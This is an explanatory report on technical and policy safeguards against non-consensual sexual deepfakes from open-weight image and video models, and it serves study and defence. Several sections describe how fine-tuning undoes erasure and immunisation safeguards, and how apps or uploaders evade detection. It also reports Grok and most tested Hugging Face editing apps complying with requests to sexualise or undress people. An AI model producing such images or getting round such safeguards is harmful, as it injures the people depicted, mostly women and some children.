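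The ratios imply roughly 76,000 other models for 1.x but only about 930 for 2.x, so people built few models of any kind on the second generation. Relative to other uses, sexual content fell by about 60%, which is a large effect but far smaller than 99.5%. The filter may also have caused some of the general unpopularity. Forum users complained that 2.0 was poor at celebrities, artists' styles and sexual content, and some said that people had abandoned it because of the last of these. But 2.x also had a different text encoder, the component that interprets the prompt, and worked at a higher resolution. These counts can't show how much each change contributed.

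Sexual content is also only a proxy for NCII. Much of it shows consenting adults or invented people, and an adapter that depicts a real woman may carry no sexual tag. Kamachee and colleagues chose the proxy because searching for NCII itself would raise legal and ethical problems. The counts come from a website's search function, which stops at 100,000 results and does not measure how often people use a model.

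The comparison is good evidence that people who make sexual content avoid a filtered model when they have an alternative. It does not show that filtering reduced how much they made, because they could still use 1.x. The comparison also suggests why a developer might hesitate to filter. Stability AI lost users with 2.x and won many of them back with SDXL, whose technical report gave no details on sexual content in the training data.

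### Removing an ability after training

Retraining a large model is expensive, so a developer may prefer to suppress an ability that the finished model already has. Researchers call this concept erasure or unlearning. A diffusion model works by predicting the noise in a picture, and a prompt shifts that prediction. One common approach trains the model to shift it the opposite way whenever the prompt asks for the unwanted content:

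target = n₀ − λ(nᶜ − n₀)

Here n₀ is the original model's prediction without a prompt, nᶜ is its prediction with a prompt for the unwanted content, and λ is a positive number that sets how strongly training steers the model away from that content.

Erasure often works well when a model is first released. In *Erased but Recoverable*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) tested whether it lasts when users later adapt the model for an unrelated purpose. They erased guns from Stable Diffusion and then fine-tuned the model to draw a particular dog. With one widely used erasure method, prompts for a gun succeeded 2% of the time before the fine-tuning and 24% afterward. The success rate rose from 20% to 51% with one kind of adversarial prompt, but fell with another.

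Li and colleagues also propose a method that makes the erasure last longer. It identifies the parts of the model that ordinary fine-tuning tends to leave unchanged, and keeps the erasure out of them. In the same dog experiment, the success rate rose only from 0% to 6%, and the erasure held as fine-tuning increased from 200 to 600 steps (each step is one small adjustment of the weights). But they offer no general guarantee against someone who deliberately teaches the model the erased content again.

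How erasure affects lawful users depends on what the developer erases. General image quality changed little in these tests, but an artist who draws consenting nude models loses a tool if the developer erases nudity. The research also lags behind the models people now download. *OPSD-Erase* (2026), which tried erasure on the newer image model Z-Image, notes that many earlier methods depend too closely on the design of Stable Diffusion 1.4 to transfer directly.

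### How much effort a safeguard can withstand

Tamper resistance is how much effort it takes to undo a safeguard by altering the weights. Some methods try to increase it through immunisation, which means preparing the model for hostile fine-tuning. *GIFT* (Abdalla, Shaheen and colleagues, 2025) alternates between two kinds of training. One preserves the model's skill with safe pictures. The other worsens its predictions on unwanted pictures and pushes its internal responses to them towards random noise, so that later fine-tuning has less to recover.

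An older immunisation method also blocked relearning, but it damaged the model's ability to learn harmless subjects. That is a serious drawback, because people download open-weight models in large part to customise them. GIFT preserved more of that ability, though Abdalla and colleagues acknowledge that GIFT may still degrade safe pictures that resemble the unwanted ones.

Kamachee and colleagues cite GIFT as resisting up to 2,500 steps of fine-tuning on sexual content. That figure is the last checkpoint in a set of sample images from an experiment on Stable Diffusion 1.5, which used 40 explicit pictures, half for the defence and half for the attack. The experiment did not test how much fine-tuning would break the protection. Abdalla and colleagues themselves say that GIFT does not guarantee full immunity and that more sophisticated methods might get round it.

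Someone determined to modify a model can also run many more than 2,500 steps. In the experiments by Creţu and colleagues, 5,000 steps took 16 minutes on one professional graphics card. The set-ups differ, but at that speed 2,500 steps would take eight minutes. Casper and colleagues similarly estimate that undoing even a safeguard that resists thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. They add that researchers who develop safeguards often report resistance to thousands of steps or more, while outside testers have typically needed only several hundred to undo them.

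Creţu and colleagues suggest that altering a protected model should take about as much effort as training one from scratch, which for Stable Diffusion 1.x took tens of thousands of hours of processor time. No published method comes close to this standard. In *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that four immunisation methods were much less effective when the modifier used a different attack from the one the developer had anticipated.

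As with adapters, only one person has to remove a model's safeguards, because everyone else can download the modified model. Tamper resistance is therefore most useful when model hosts take down these uploads, since each offender then has to remove the safeguards or find someone who will.

### What the developers of ten video models reported

Safeguards differ so much in strength that developers' choice of them matters. Kamachee and colleagues studied this choice for open-weight video models, where they see the pattern of 2022 repeating. They selected ten model families, each with more than 10,000 downloads on Hugging Face in the month before 8 October 2025, and first asked which of them people use for sexual content.

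Researchers counted search results for each model family's name in settings with and without sexual content. They calculated each family's "market share", or its share of all results, in each setting, then divided its share in the sexual settings by its share in the others. A ratio above 1 means that the family is more prominent in sexual content than elsewhere. Wan 2.x, from the Chinese company Alibaba, had the highest ratio.

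| Where Kamachee and colleagues searched | Wan's share of other results | Wan's share of sexual results | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discussions on six Reddit forums | 15.8% | 40.1% | 2.54 |
| Models on Civitai and an archive of it | 41.2% | 62.0% | 1.50 |
| Videos on Civitai | 90.6% | 94.1% | 1.04 |

Wan accounted for 94% of the sexual videos, but also for almost as large a share of the other videos on the same site. The Reddit figures are better evidence that people prefer it for sexual content in particular. Kamachee and colleagues also describe Stable Video Diffusion, HunyuanVideo and LTX-Video as disproportionately used for sexual content. This claim is less convincing, because each of these families has a ratio above 1 in only one of the places where they measured it. The method is also crude, because some of the names they searched for, such as Cosmos and Mochi, are ordinary words,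 and search results don't measure how many people use a model.

They then read the developers' technical reports and licences, and wrote to all ten developers. Only the CogVideoX team replied.

| Safeguard | Families whose developers reported it |
|---|---|
| Filtering sexual content from training data | Wan 2.x (one sentence); CogVideoX (by email, without details) |
| Unlearning or tamper resistance | None |
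| Testing for sexual content | Cosmos; CogVideoX (by email, without details) |
| Testing under fine-tuning | None |
| Staged release | None |
| Licence that prohibits NCII | Stable Video Diffusion, HunyuanVideo, AnimateDiff-Lightning, Stable Virtual Camera, Cosmos |

The developers of the other three families, LTX-Video, SeedVR2 and Mochi 1, mentioned none of these safeguards. Developers may do more than they report, and Kamachee and colleagues read only what was available in English. But none of the ten developers mentioned testing under fine-tuning, which would be surprising if the practice were common.

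In the study, Alibaba is one of only two developers that reported any filtering, yet its Wan family is the one most associated with sexual content. The filter may have been weak, or users may prefer Wan because it makes better videos. Alibaba has published too little about the filter for anyone to tell. *Haste Makes Waste?* reports that developers of image models also usually do not disclose details of their training data.

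Friedrich and colleagues tested 17 open-weight image models released between October 2022 and early 2026 and found that the share of unsafe output rose by about six percentage points a year. The trend does not show which safeguards developers dropped or never tried, but it gives no sign that safeguards have kept pace with the models' abilities. Friedrich's affiliations include Black Forest Labs, the developer of Flux.

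### Testing, staged release and licences

Testing under hostile fine-tuning means altering the finished model as an abuser might, on a fixed budget, and recording how soon the unwanted ability returns. The developer can then learn whether a safeguard is worth relying on before deciding whether to release the model, though the test alone protects nobody. Lawful users lose nothing except perhaps some time.

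Casper and colleagues know of only one leading open-weight model whose developer reported such tests before release, OpenAI's language model gpt-oss. They also say the results are hard to compare, because a safeguard that withstands one attack can fail against another and there is no agreed list of attacks to try. For child abuse material, a developer has to rely on stand-ins like the one Creţu and colleagues used.

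In a staged release, the developer widens access gradually. It might start with a small group of testers, then offer the model as an online service, perhaps letting customers fine-tune it, and publish the weights last. While the model runs only on the developer's computers, the developer can see what people try to make and correct weaknesses. After the weights are published, it can do neither, though it keeps what it has learned. Staging delays access for researchers and artists, and running an online service is harder for a university group than for Alibaba. Developers also have to test for the right problems during the trial period. Stability AI held a trial before it published Stable Diffusion 1.0 but reportedly did not test for NCII.

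Some schemes would let developers permanently keep some control over a released model, for example by holding a few of its layers on their own servers. Casper and colleagues report that attackers can easily reconstruct small missing portions. Users also cannot run the whole model independently, which removes much of what makes open weights useful.

Licence terms cost a developer almost nothing, which may be why they are the most common safeguard in the table above. They are almost useless against an anonymous individual. They could matter more against an identifiable company with assets that builds a service on the model, because the developer could sue it for breach. The developer would have to prove that the service runs on that model. Casper and colleagues describe methods that infer a model's ancestry from its weights, which could help, but investigators could not apply them to a service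 that keeps its weights private.

### Marks in the output and the EU duty

A developer can also build a model to put a mark in its output that software can read but people do not notice. The mark helps a platform, a journalist or a bank recognise an imitation, though it does not prevent one. Lawful users lose little except the option of passing off generated work as a recording. Some voice models already mark their output this way.

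How easily a watermark can be removed depends on where the developer puts it. If a separate program adds it after the picture is finished, anyone running the model at home can leave that program out. Casper and colleagues say that watermarks that depend on special software during generation can be left out in the same way. Training the watermark into the weights makes it harder to remove, but surveys of these methods describe a continuing trade-off between making it robust and making it imperceptible. A watermark in the weights could also help show which model made a fake, which today's classifiers do poorly.

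Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act now requires providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as artificial (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). The marks must be robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible". Tools that only assist with standard editing are exempt. For systems already on the market before 2 August 2026, a grace period ended on 2 December 2026. The EU's ban on systems for making non-consensual intimate images took effect the same day. A provider that does not comply with the marking rule risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small companies.

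The duty should work best on online services run by companies that the EU can fine. With open-weight models, a developer can build a mark into the official version, and people who use that version unaltered will usually leave it in place. The rule is practically unenforceable against someone who alters the model to remove the mark and runs it privately. The wording also does not fully settle who must do the marking when a developer publishes only weights and somebody else builds a usable system from them.

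If marks become common, people may assume that unmarked pictures are genuine, which would help offenders who remove the marks. Marks also don't help the victim of a sexual image that everyone already knows is fake. They are more useful against political fakes, if platforms look for them. In a fraudulent call, they help only if the carrier or conferencing service checks for them before the victim pays.

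### Grok and the role of openness

The Grok episode of winter 2025–26 showed that sexual deepfake abuse can happen on a large scale without open weights, since xAI had not released the model's weights.

xAI had chosen to be permissive. Kamachee and colleagues point out that, unusually for a leading closed video model, Grok's deliberately allowed sexual content. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (2026), a study of requests on X, found that most of the abuse consisted of editing pictures of existing people to sexualise them. Many of the individual edits looked harmless out of context, so a filter that reads one instruction at a time would miss them. The study recommends that safeguards consider the whole exchange, including the photograph and the combined effect of the edits.

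Comparing Grok with three earlier releases helps to separate openness from the strength of the safeguards.

| Model | Weights | Safeguards against sexual imagery | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 2 | Closed | Extensive | No known large-scale use for NCII |
| Grok, winter 2025–26 | Closed | Weak | Thousands of sexualised images an hour |
| Stable Diffusion 1.x | Open | Easy to disable | A leading tool for NCII |
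| Stable Diffusion 2.x | Open | Filtered training data | Little sexual content, and little use of any kind |

In these four cases, the strength of the safeguards predicts the outcome better than openness does. Four cases prove little, especially because the models differ in age and quality and Grok was built into a social network where users could find both their targets and an audience. But they suggest that a model still needs safeguards when its weights are closed.

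Releasing a model's weights limits which safeguards are possible, because only a company that runs the model itself can examine a whole exchange before the model responds, or withdraw a function that people abuse.

Kamachee and colleagues also measured Grok with their Reddit method in November 2025, before the worst of the episode. Grok accounted for 12.7% of the discussions of sexual content, with a ratio of 0.58. Their comparison with Wan is rough, because they give Wan a ratio of 1.39 in that comparison but 2.54 in their main results, and don't explain the difference.

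### When unsafe models are already available

A developer might object that adding safeguards to a new model isn't worth the effort, because offenders can use old models such as Wan and Stable Diffusion 1.x, which are already on many private computers. Kamachee and colleagues call this the "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument.

Marginal risk is the harm people do after a model's release minus the harm they would have done without it. By this standard, abuse that existing tools already make just as easy should not count against a new model. This is a sensible way to judge a single release. If a new image model is no better at likenesses than the models already in circulation and no easier to use, withholding it would deprive artists of a tool and protect almost nobody.

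Marginal risk is difficult to judge because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten developers publish models one after another, and each model raises the total harm by 5%. Each developer can truthfully say that its contribution is small, but together they raise the harm by 63%. Marginal risk also differs between offenders. A new model may not help a skilled user who already has working tools, but it may greatly help a teenager who could not get the older models to run.

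Kamachee and colleagues reply to the objection with evidence about friction, the small obstacles that make an activity more trouble than it is worth. They cite research that found that removing links to pirated works from search results increased legal sales by 11–14%, even though determined users could still find pirated copies. Many people who make sexual deepfakes are minors with little technical skill, so they may give up just as easily.

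The comparison with piracy is encouraging but imperfect. A person who cannot find a pirated film can buy it, but someone who wants a sexual image of a classmate has no lawful substitute and might search harder. The piracy research also concerns how easily people find something, which search engines and model hosts control more than developers do, so it is better evidence for removing models from popular sites than for filtering the next model's training data.

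The other reply is that old models become outdated. If every new model had effective safeguards, offenders would have to choose between an older model without them and a better one that is hard to misuse. The Stable Diffusion figures support this in part. People who wanted sexual content avoided the filtered 2.x, but they built 19,015 sexual-content models on SDXL once it offered better pictures without an effective filter. If Stability AI had also filtered SDXL, many of them might have kept using 2022 technology, at least until another developer released something better.

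That last condition is the weak point, because offenders need only one capable model without safeguards. Older models can also take years to fall out of use. Creţu and colleagues chose Stable Diffusion 1.x for experiments published in December 2025 because it was still popular with people who make child abuse material, more than three years after its release. Video quality is still improving quickly, so old video models should lose their appeal sooner, and safeguards in the next few releases could achieve more for video than they now can for still images. How long older models remain in wide use will also depend on the sites that distribute them.

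## Acting at the sites that host models

A few sites host most of the adapters that people share. Kamachee and colleagues found that a small number of hosts, including Civitai, distribute most variants of the video models used to make sexual videos. These hosts can refuse or delete files that other people made from a developer's model.

Regulators can also reach the largest host, Hugging Face, which has an office in New York. Nvidia agreed to buy the company in September 2026 for about $12.9 billion. Huang (2026), in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, says the site has more than 3 million models and 18 million users, and promises that it will stay open to every model builder. It is less clear whether a host can recognise an abusive file among millions, and whether offenders go elsewhere when it does.

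### Counting the likeness models

The best-known count of likeness models, almost 35,000, comes mainly from a single Civitai tag. Hawkins and colleagues collected the records of every model that its uploader had tagged "Celebrity", from the site's launch in November 2022 to December 2024, and found 34,439 models with 14.9 million downloads in total. Users added almost 2,400 of these models in December 2024.

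The tag also covers people who are not film stars. More than 1,000 of the models also had tags referring to Instagram, and one was of a person with fewer than 10,000 followers there. Downloads measure interest in the models rather than the number of fakes made, because one person may never use a file and another may make thousands of pictures with it.

The finding that 96% of the models depict women comes from a smaller sample. Hawkins and colleagues searched Civitai and Hugging Face for models with Stable Diffusion or Flux in their names, left out those with few downloads, and read the names and descriptions of the remaining 15,349. About 2,080 were likeness models. They made up 18% of the Civitai sample and 4% of the Hugging Face sample. The two shares are not strictly comparable because the Civitai sample included only adapters.

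For *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025), Wagner and Cetinic collected the records of 231,252 models and 40.6 million images from Civitai over roughly the same period. They put likeness adapters at about 15% of all adapters, or some 33,000. This is close to the other count, but both studies relied on labels from Civitai and its users, so neither is an independent check on the other.

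The number of these models made for sexual images is harder to determine. Uploaders tagged 14.5% of the "Celebrity" models "sexy", but only 0.2% "nude". They had a reason to be discreet, because Civitai prohibited sexual or suggestive pictures of real people. The rule applied to the pictures on display, not to what an adapter could produce, so an uploader could comply by posting a sample picture of the woman fully dressed.

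### Civitai's ban and the copies on Hugging Face

In the spring of 2025, Civitai lost its card processor. Payment firms had been pressuring the site about its sexual content, and it had already told users that its rules would have to change. In May it banned all models of real people and gave uploaders a short time before it removed the models.

According to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*, Wagner and Cetinic's data show that Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models under the new rule. That exceeds the earlier count of 34,439, but five more months of uploads at the December rate would have raised that count to about 46,000, and the ban also covered people not tagged as celebrities.

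The new rule was easier to enforce than the old one because moderators only had to decide whether a model depicted a real person, not guess how people would use it. It was also blunter, since it removed models that people might well have wanted for satire, such as the two of Vladimir Putin that 404 Media found among the deleted files.

The episode also shows how much a host's incentives matter. Civitai could have adopted this rule earlier, but did so only when it risked losing its ability to take payments. Users had tipped the makers of likeness models a total of only about $1,500, so the models were probably worth more to the site for the visitors they attracted than for the tips.

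Users began organising an archive before the ban took effect. They downloaded the models from Civitai and uploaded them to Hugging Face under names such as "Test model", which did not identify the person depicted. A separate website linked each deleted model to its new address. In July 2025, 404 Media used this site to look up models from Wagner and Cetinic's list of deletions and found more than 5,000 on Hugging Face.

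That is roughly one in ten of the deleted models, and it is a minimum for the share that survived the ban. The count covers only the copies on one host that one archive had indexed, and the archive's members were still adding more. It leaves out other sites, private groups and the computers of everyone who had downloaded a model before May.

The ratio is an even poorer measure of how much use survived, because downloads were very uneven. The hundred most popular "Celebrity" models in Hawkins and colleagues' data were 0.3% of the total but accounted for almost 10% of the downloads. If the archivists saved popular models first, a tenth of the files could have served far more than a tenth of the users.

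However, the copies were much harder to find. Someone who had typed an actress's name into Civitai's search box now had to know about a second website, which may have put off casual users. The ratio also excludes new models, which Civitai had been receiving at a rate of thousands a month, so it doesn't show how many of those moved to other sites.

### How long removal took

404 Media asked Hugging Face for comment several times and received no reply. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* reported that the models were still online more than a week after 404 Media's article appeared. One of them, online for almost five months, was for making sexual images of an actress with a teenage appearance.

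Transformer then sent Hugging Face the addresses of the models it had reviewed. By 24 July 2025 the company had removed some but not all of them, and had not closed the accounts of the few users who had uploaded much of the archive. Its head of communications said that staff were always working to identify content that broke the guidelines, and asked people to report specific examples.

Eleven months later, Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* found a user offering more than a dozen adapters for making nude images of people in and around politics, including sitting members of Congress. Most of the uploaders from the earlier investigation still had accounts, although Hugging Face had removed some or all of their files.

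In these cases, Hugging Face acted when someone gave it exact addresses, but apparently not when a news article described the problem in general terms. Journalists see only what is still online, so their reports cannot show how much the company removes on its own initiative.

Relying on notices takes a host little effort and puts few lawful models at risk of removal, but it leaves other people to find the offending models. A woman who searches a host for her own name will not find an adapter trained on her likeness if it is called "Test model". If she finds it some other way, any number of people may already have copied it.

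Moderators also need a rule that clearly covers likeness models. Hawkins and colleagues reported that in late 2024 Hugging Face's policy prohibited content published without the explicit consent of the people represented, and concluded that all the likeness models they had found there probably broke it. In July 2025, 404 Media found nothing in the policy that explicitly forbade likeness models. The company may have changed the wording in between, or the two sources may have disagreed about whether a file of model weights "represents" anyone. A rule that names likeness models, as Civitai's does, avoids this ambiguity.

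Civitai's handling of child abuse material had already shown that a host can act before anyone complains. The company reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models designed to produce such material, and removing about five to ten models a month. Hawkins and colleagues found no model on the site for producing photorealistic children, but they judged models by their descriptions and did not run them.

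### When the host also runs the model

A host that only stores an adapter, like a developer that has published its weights, cannot see what people make with it on their own computers. But Hugging Face also runs models for its users, through small web apps called "Spaces". A user supplies the code, Hugging Face runs it, and visitors use the app in a browser. If the app edits pictures, the visitor's photograph, the instruction and the finished image all pass through it on Hugging Face's site, so the company could check all three. It can also switch the app off for everybody at once. Visitors need no graphics card or technical skill, so an app that undresses people in photographs is in practice a ready-made service.

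Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026), in *Unmoderated by Design*, examined these apps for the European non-profit AI Forensics. To check for safeguards, they collected up to 100 of the most-liked Spaces for each of 14 generative tasks on 25 June 2026, and had a language model read the source code of those that produce images or video. About 3% checked their output for sexual content, and none checked the photographs or instructions that visitors submitted. The review covered only the apps' own code, so it could have missed a filter in an outside service that an app relied on.

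They then tested the models behind the nine image-editing Spaces that Hugging Face ranked as most relevant. They gave each one an AI-generated picture of a person and a single plain instruction to undress her. Seven of the nine complied. The sample was small, but it covered the site's most prominent editing tools. Stan (2026) notes in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* that Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT refuse such requests.

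Bouchaud and Semenzin put their own image-editing Spaces online for a week to find out what visitors ask for. The apps recorded each request and returned an error message instead of a picture. After removing duplicates, they had 1,081 requests in 33 languages. They used a second AI model to sort the requests into categories and checked a subset of its decisions by hand.

The model classified 73% of the requests as sexual. Of these, 83%, or about 650 in a week, were for undressing or otherwise sexualising the person in the photograph. Women made up 95% of the people targeted. In 6.7% of the sexual requests, or about 50, the target was a child. Only 3.6% of requests involved a recognisable public figure, although some of the other people may have been AI-generated.

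Bouchaud and Semenzin call 73% a lower bound because they had not advertised their apps for sexual use, but that is uncertain. A visitor who received an error message may have tried again in different words, and each new wording counted as another request. People whom other services had turned away may also have been trying every new app they could find. The experiment still shows that an ordinary-looking image editor without safeguards can quickly attract many abusive requests.

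Loupia (2026), in *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA*, reports that France's High Commissioner for Children referred the findings to the European Commission, the French media regulator and the police service that handles reports of illegal content. In the United States, Senator Margaret Hassan, the ranking member of the Joint Economic Committee, wrote to Hugging Face on 30 July 2026 (Joint Economic Committee, 2026). According to her letter, the company had reportedly acknowledged to WIRED a "gap" in the adoption of safeguards by some developers of image-editing tools and said it was working on this. It had also reportedly said that filtering prompts or scanning outputs across the whole platform would not be technically possible.

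The second statement is partly right, because each Space runs code that a stranger wrote, and one filter may not be able to distinguish instructions from finished pictures in an arbitrary program. But the host can find out what an app can do without watching every request.

In *Automated Detection of NCII Capability*, Bouchaud and Faddoul (2026) propose testing the apps themselves. Their method checks whether the result contains both sexual content and a face that matches the one in the original photograph. Both are necessary because a nude picture of an invented person is not NCII. They note that 83% of the 55 most popular image-editing Spaces use Gradio, a framework that lets a program operate almost any app automatically. In August 2026, their prototype found several Spaces that could undress people in photographs.

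The paper does not report how often the prototype was wrong, and it acknowledges several gaps. Somebody has to choose how similar two faces must be to count as a match. A nudity detector can miss degrading pictures of a clothed person, and the face comparison does not work when a user names a celebrity without supplying a photograph. An app's author could also try to make the app detect the test and behave differently during it. Still, the test uses the host's own pictures, so the host does not have to inspect what lawful users submit.

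If most leading image editors fail the test, deleting them all would hurt people who use them to restore old photographs and remove backgrounds. Hugging Face could instead require an output filter on any image editor that runs on its computers. The few Spaces (apps hosted on Hugging Face) with any moderation typically use the classifier released with Stable Diffusion. A visitor to a Space cannot switch the filter off, as a user at home can, and Hugging Face can require the app's author to leave it on.

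### What Australia obtained from Hugging Face

Australia's eSafety Commissioner raised concerns with Hugging Face about its compliance with the country's online safety rules. According to eSafety (2025), Australians had downloaded models from hosts such as Hugging Face and used them to make child sexual exploitation material, some of it depicting real children. The regulator compared hosts to app stores and called them "gatekeepers" of powerful models.

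Hugging Face then changed its terms of service to require all account holders to take steps to minimise the risk that people will use the models they upload to produce child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material. BABL AI's *eSafety Forces Major 'Nudify' Provider Out of Australia* adds that the company must act against users who break these terms, or risk penalties of up to A$49.5 million.

The change applies to account holders everywhere, so a regulator in a country of under 30 million people altered the rules for uploaders worldwide. But the new terms do not specifically address sexual images of adults, which make up most of the abuse described above. They also give uploaders the first duty to prevent misuse. A person who disguises a banned adapter as a test file is unlikely to do that, so the terms will affect them only if Hugging Face finds the file.

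The Spaces audit took place about seven months after eSafety announced the change. It examined apps and did not look at what uploaders had done to make their models safer, so it does not directly test the new terms. But popular apps were still accepting photographs and instructions without any check, so the new terms had evidently not been enough to make filters normal. Some visitors to the experimental apps were asking for sexual images of children.

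### Recognising a file that another host has banned

A host can recognise a known file by its hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents. Civitai identifies its models by a type of hash called SHA-256. Identical files always have the same hash and different files practically never do, so comparing new uploads with a list of banned hashes takes little computation and causes almost no false alarms.

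Such a list might have stopped many of the copies from Civitai. The spreadsheet that Wagner and Cetinic gave 404 Media included the hash of every deleted model, and the archive's website let users search by hash. With the same spreadsheet, Hugging Face could have refused every unaltered copy at upload.

The method fails as soon as the file changes. An adapter affects the base model only through BA, the product of its two matrices. If someone doubles every number in B and halves every number in A, then

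(2B)(½A) = BA

and the adapter draws the same pictures as before. Almost every number in the file is different, though, so its hash is completely different too. Even changing one word of a description stored inside the file has this effect.

A host could calculate BA and compare that instead. This would detect copies despite the doubling and halving and, with some tolerance, despite small changes to the numbers. It would probably miss a new adapter trained on the same photographs. Matching is therefore most useful against bulk copying, because it forces people to alter or remake thousands of files they could otherwise move automatically.

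If hosts share a list, someone has to decide what goes on it. Civitai has deleted models that another host might reasonably allow, such as those of Putin, so a shared list needs to record why each file is there, and uploaders need a way to appeal. Hosts should also keep the list confidential, because people looking for banned models can use a list of hashes as a catalogue, as the archive's website shows.

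### Screening new uploads

No list covers a newly made adapter. A host can look at the sample pictures on the adapter's page, but the uploader chooses those and may post none. The host can also run the adapter and examine the results. If one picture takes five seconds, making twenty from each of a million uploads would take about 28,000 hours of processor time, which a large host can afford.

The host can then compare the faces with those of well-known people. This won't identify a private person, but the host can notice that an adapter repeatedly draws the same face. That face could belong to a real person or an invented character, so it makes sense for the host to ask the uploader about it. An uploader can make the test harder by training the adapter to respond only to an unusual word that the host does not know.

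Checking a model by running it is not an option if the output might be child abuse material. *Detecting inappropriate material used to train AI image generation models* (2026) proposes several ways to examine a model without generating images, including inspecting its parameters. These methods still need to be tested in controlled experiments.

All automatic screening produces false alarms, and their number depends heavily on how common abuse is. Suppose a host receives one million uploads, of which 1% are abusive. Its detector catches 95% of the abusive files and wrongly flags 2% of the others.

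- Of the 10,000 abusive files, it flags 9,500 and misses 500.
- Of the 990,000 other files, it wrongly flags 19,800.

Only 9,500 of the 29,300 flags are correct, or about a third. Although the detector seems very accurate, a host that deleted every flagged file would remove about twice as many lawful models as abusive ones. People therefore have to review the flags. At five minutes each, reviewing them all would take about 2,400 hours, or a little over a year's work for one person. The cost of that review is a weak excuse for a company worth billions of dollars not to screen.

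The same detector performs very differently on hosts with more or less abuse. For one million uploads:

| Share of uploads that break the rule | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 950 | 19,980 | 5% |
| 1% | 9,500 | 19,800 | 32% |
| 15% | 142,500 | 17,000 | 89% |

If the rule forbids all likeness models, the last row is close to Civitai's position before the ban, when about 15% of its adapters imitated real people. A general host like Hugging Face, where most models have nothing to do with pictures of people, is nearer the top. It can improve its results by screening only image and video adapters, where likeness models are more common. The detection rate will probably fall over time, because uploaders can keep changing a file until it passes.

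### Checking uploaders and limiting downloads

A host can also focus on uploaders. Hawkins and colleagues found that 2,804 users had uploaded all the "Celebrity" models on Civitai, and that one of them had uploaded 975. About half had uploaded only one model each, so the other 1,407 users accounted for 96% of the total. Removing the most active of them could have slowed the supply considerably.

Closing an account achieves little if its owner can open another in a few minutes. Identity checks would make this harder and give investigators a name. But they would also expose lawful uploaders to data leaks, including those who make legal erotic art under a pseudonym and prefer not to identify themselves. A host could reduce this risk by asking for identification only from people who upload adapters that reproduce a particular person's face.

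Hawkins and colleagues suggest that hosts also require evidence of consent before they accept such an adapter. An actor who wants to license her likeness could provide it, and so could an artist who pays someone to pose. Somebody using photographs of a colleague without permission would have to forge it. Checking the evidence takes work, and a strict rule would exclude most satire of politicians unless the host made an exception for it.

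Hosts can gate downloads, for example by requiring an account or a minimum age. The nudification adapters that Transformer found on Hugging Face in June 2026 had no age check, but the host should delete those files rather than gate them, because its own rules prohibit them. Gating is better suited to lawful models that are easy to abuse, such as a base model for making pornography. It could discourage minors and casual users, though the host has no control over the file after the download.

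## Acting at compute providers

Someone who has downloaded a model and an adapter still needs a processor for training or generating. Some people use the graphics card in their own computer. Others rent a processor by the hour or send their request to a company that runs the model and returns a finished picture. Rental firms and companies that run models are both compute providers, but they know very different things about their customers.

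### What each supplier can see

| Where the model runs | What the supplier can see | What it can refuse | What privacy the customer loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home graphics card | The sale of the card | Nothing after the sale | None |
| Rented processor | The account, the payment, the hours used and the amount of data moved | The whole account | Anonymity, and the contents of the machine if the provider inspects it |
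| Company that runs the model | Each photograph, instruction and result | A single request or the whole account | The pictures and instructions themselves |

A shop cannot tell whether the buyer of a graphics card wants it for games, film editing or abuse. A manufacturer could in theory build monitoring into the card's software, but it would then watch what millions of people do on their own computers, and offenders would have a strong reason to remove the software.

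Someone who rents a processor gets something close to an empty computer. The law firm Cozen O'Connor's *U.S. Department of Commerce Proposes a New KYC Rule* (2024) quotes an official definition of such services, under which the customer can run software "that is not predefined". Billing records may show that a graphics card was busy for fifteen minutes, but they look the same whether the customer was training a model on a colleague's face or on a new shoe for an advertisement. The provider could search customers' disks for known abusive files, but those disks also hold confidential material such as medical records and unreleased products. There is little public evidence on how far rental companies look inside customers' machines, so the amount of abuse they miss is unknown. They can close an account after a complaint, but a short job will have finished by then.

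A company that runs the model can check the photograph, the instruction and the result, as Hugging Face could with the demonstration apps on its site, but it cannot tell whether the person pictured consented. A single request to undress someone may come from the person in the picture, but it is much harder to find an innocent explanation for ten thousand such requests from one business customer, nearly all showing different people. This kind of provider is therefore better at recognising an abusive service than an abusive individual. Its checks also intrude most on privacy, because they cover lawful customers' pictures too. An automatic filter that keeps no copies would be less intrusive, but it would leave less evidence for an investigation.

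Some providers let customers upload their own model, which the provider then runs on request. The pictures pass through the provider's machines, but the provider may not know what the model does.

### Fifteen minutes of computing

Rules based on computing power mostly target very large training runs. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to pose a systemic risk, and its developer has extra duties.

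An adapter needs about 15 minutes on a consumer graphics card, according to the tutorial that Hawkins and colleagues cite. If the card performs at most 10¹⁴ operations a second, the total is

900 × 10¹⁴ = 9 × 10¹⁶

or just under 10¹⁷. That is about a hundred million times below the EU threshold. If renting the card costs 50 cents an hour, an illustrative price, the job costs about 12 cents. Training all of the almost 35,000 likeness models that Hawkins and colleagues found would take roughly 3 × 10²¹ operations at this rate, still only about a three-thousandth of the threshold, and would cost some $4,400.

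Training an adapter for impersonation takes too little computing to reach the threshold in rules built for large training runs, and generating a picture takes even less. Lowering the threshold would not help, because a limit low enough to catch one adapter would also catch a student's coursework and an evening of video games.

### What a popular service needs

Ready-made services use far more processing power than any one of their users. An article from USENIX, an association for computing researchers, notes that customers of "nudifier" sites need no processors of their own, so the operator has to obtain them. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Mapping the 'Nudify' Tools Ecosystem* (2026) identified 181 such websites with more than 40 million unique visitors a month. Mantzarlis's *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (2026) reports that the most popular ones alone had more than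 38 million visits in October 2026.

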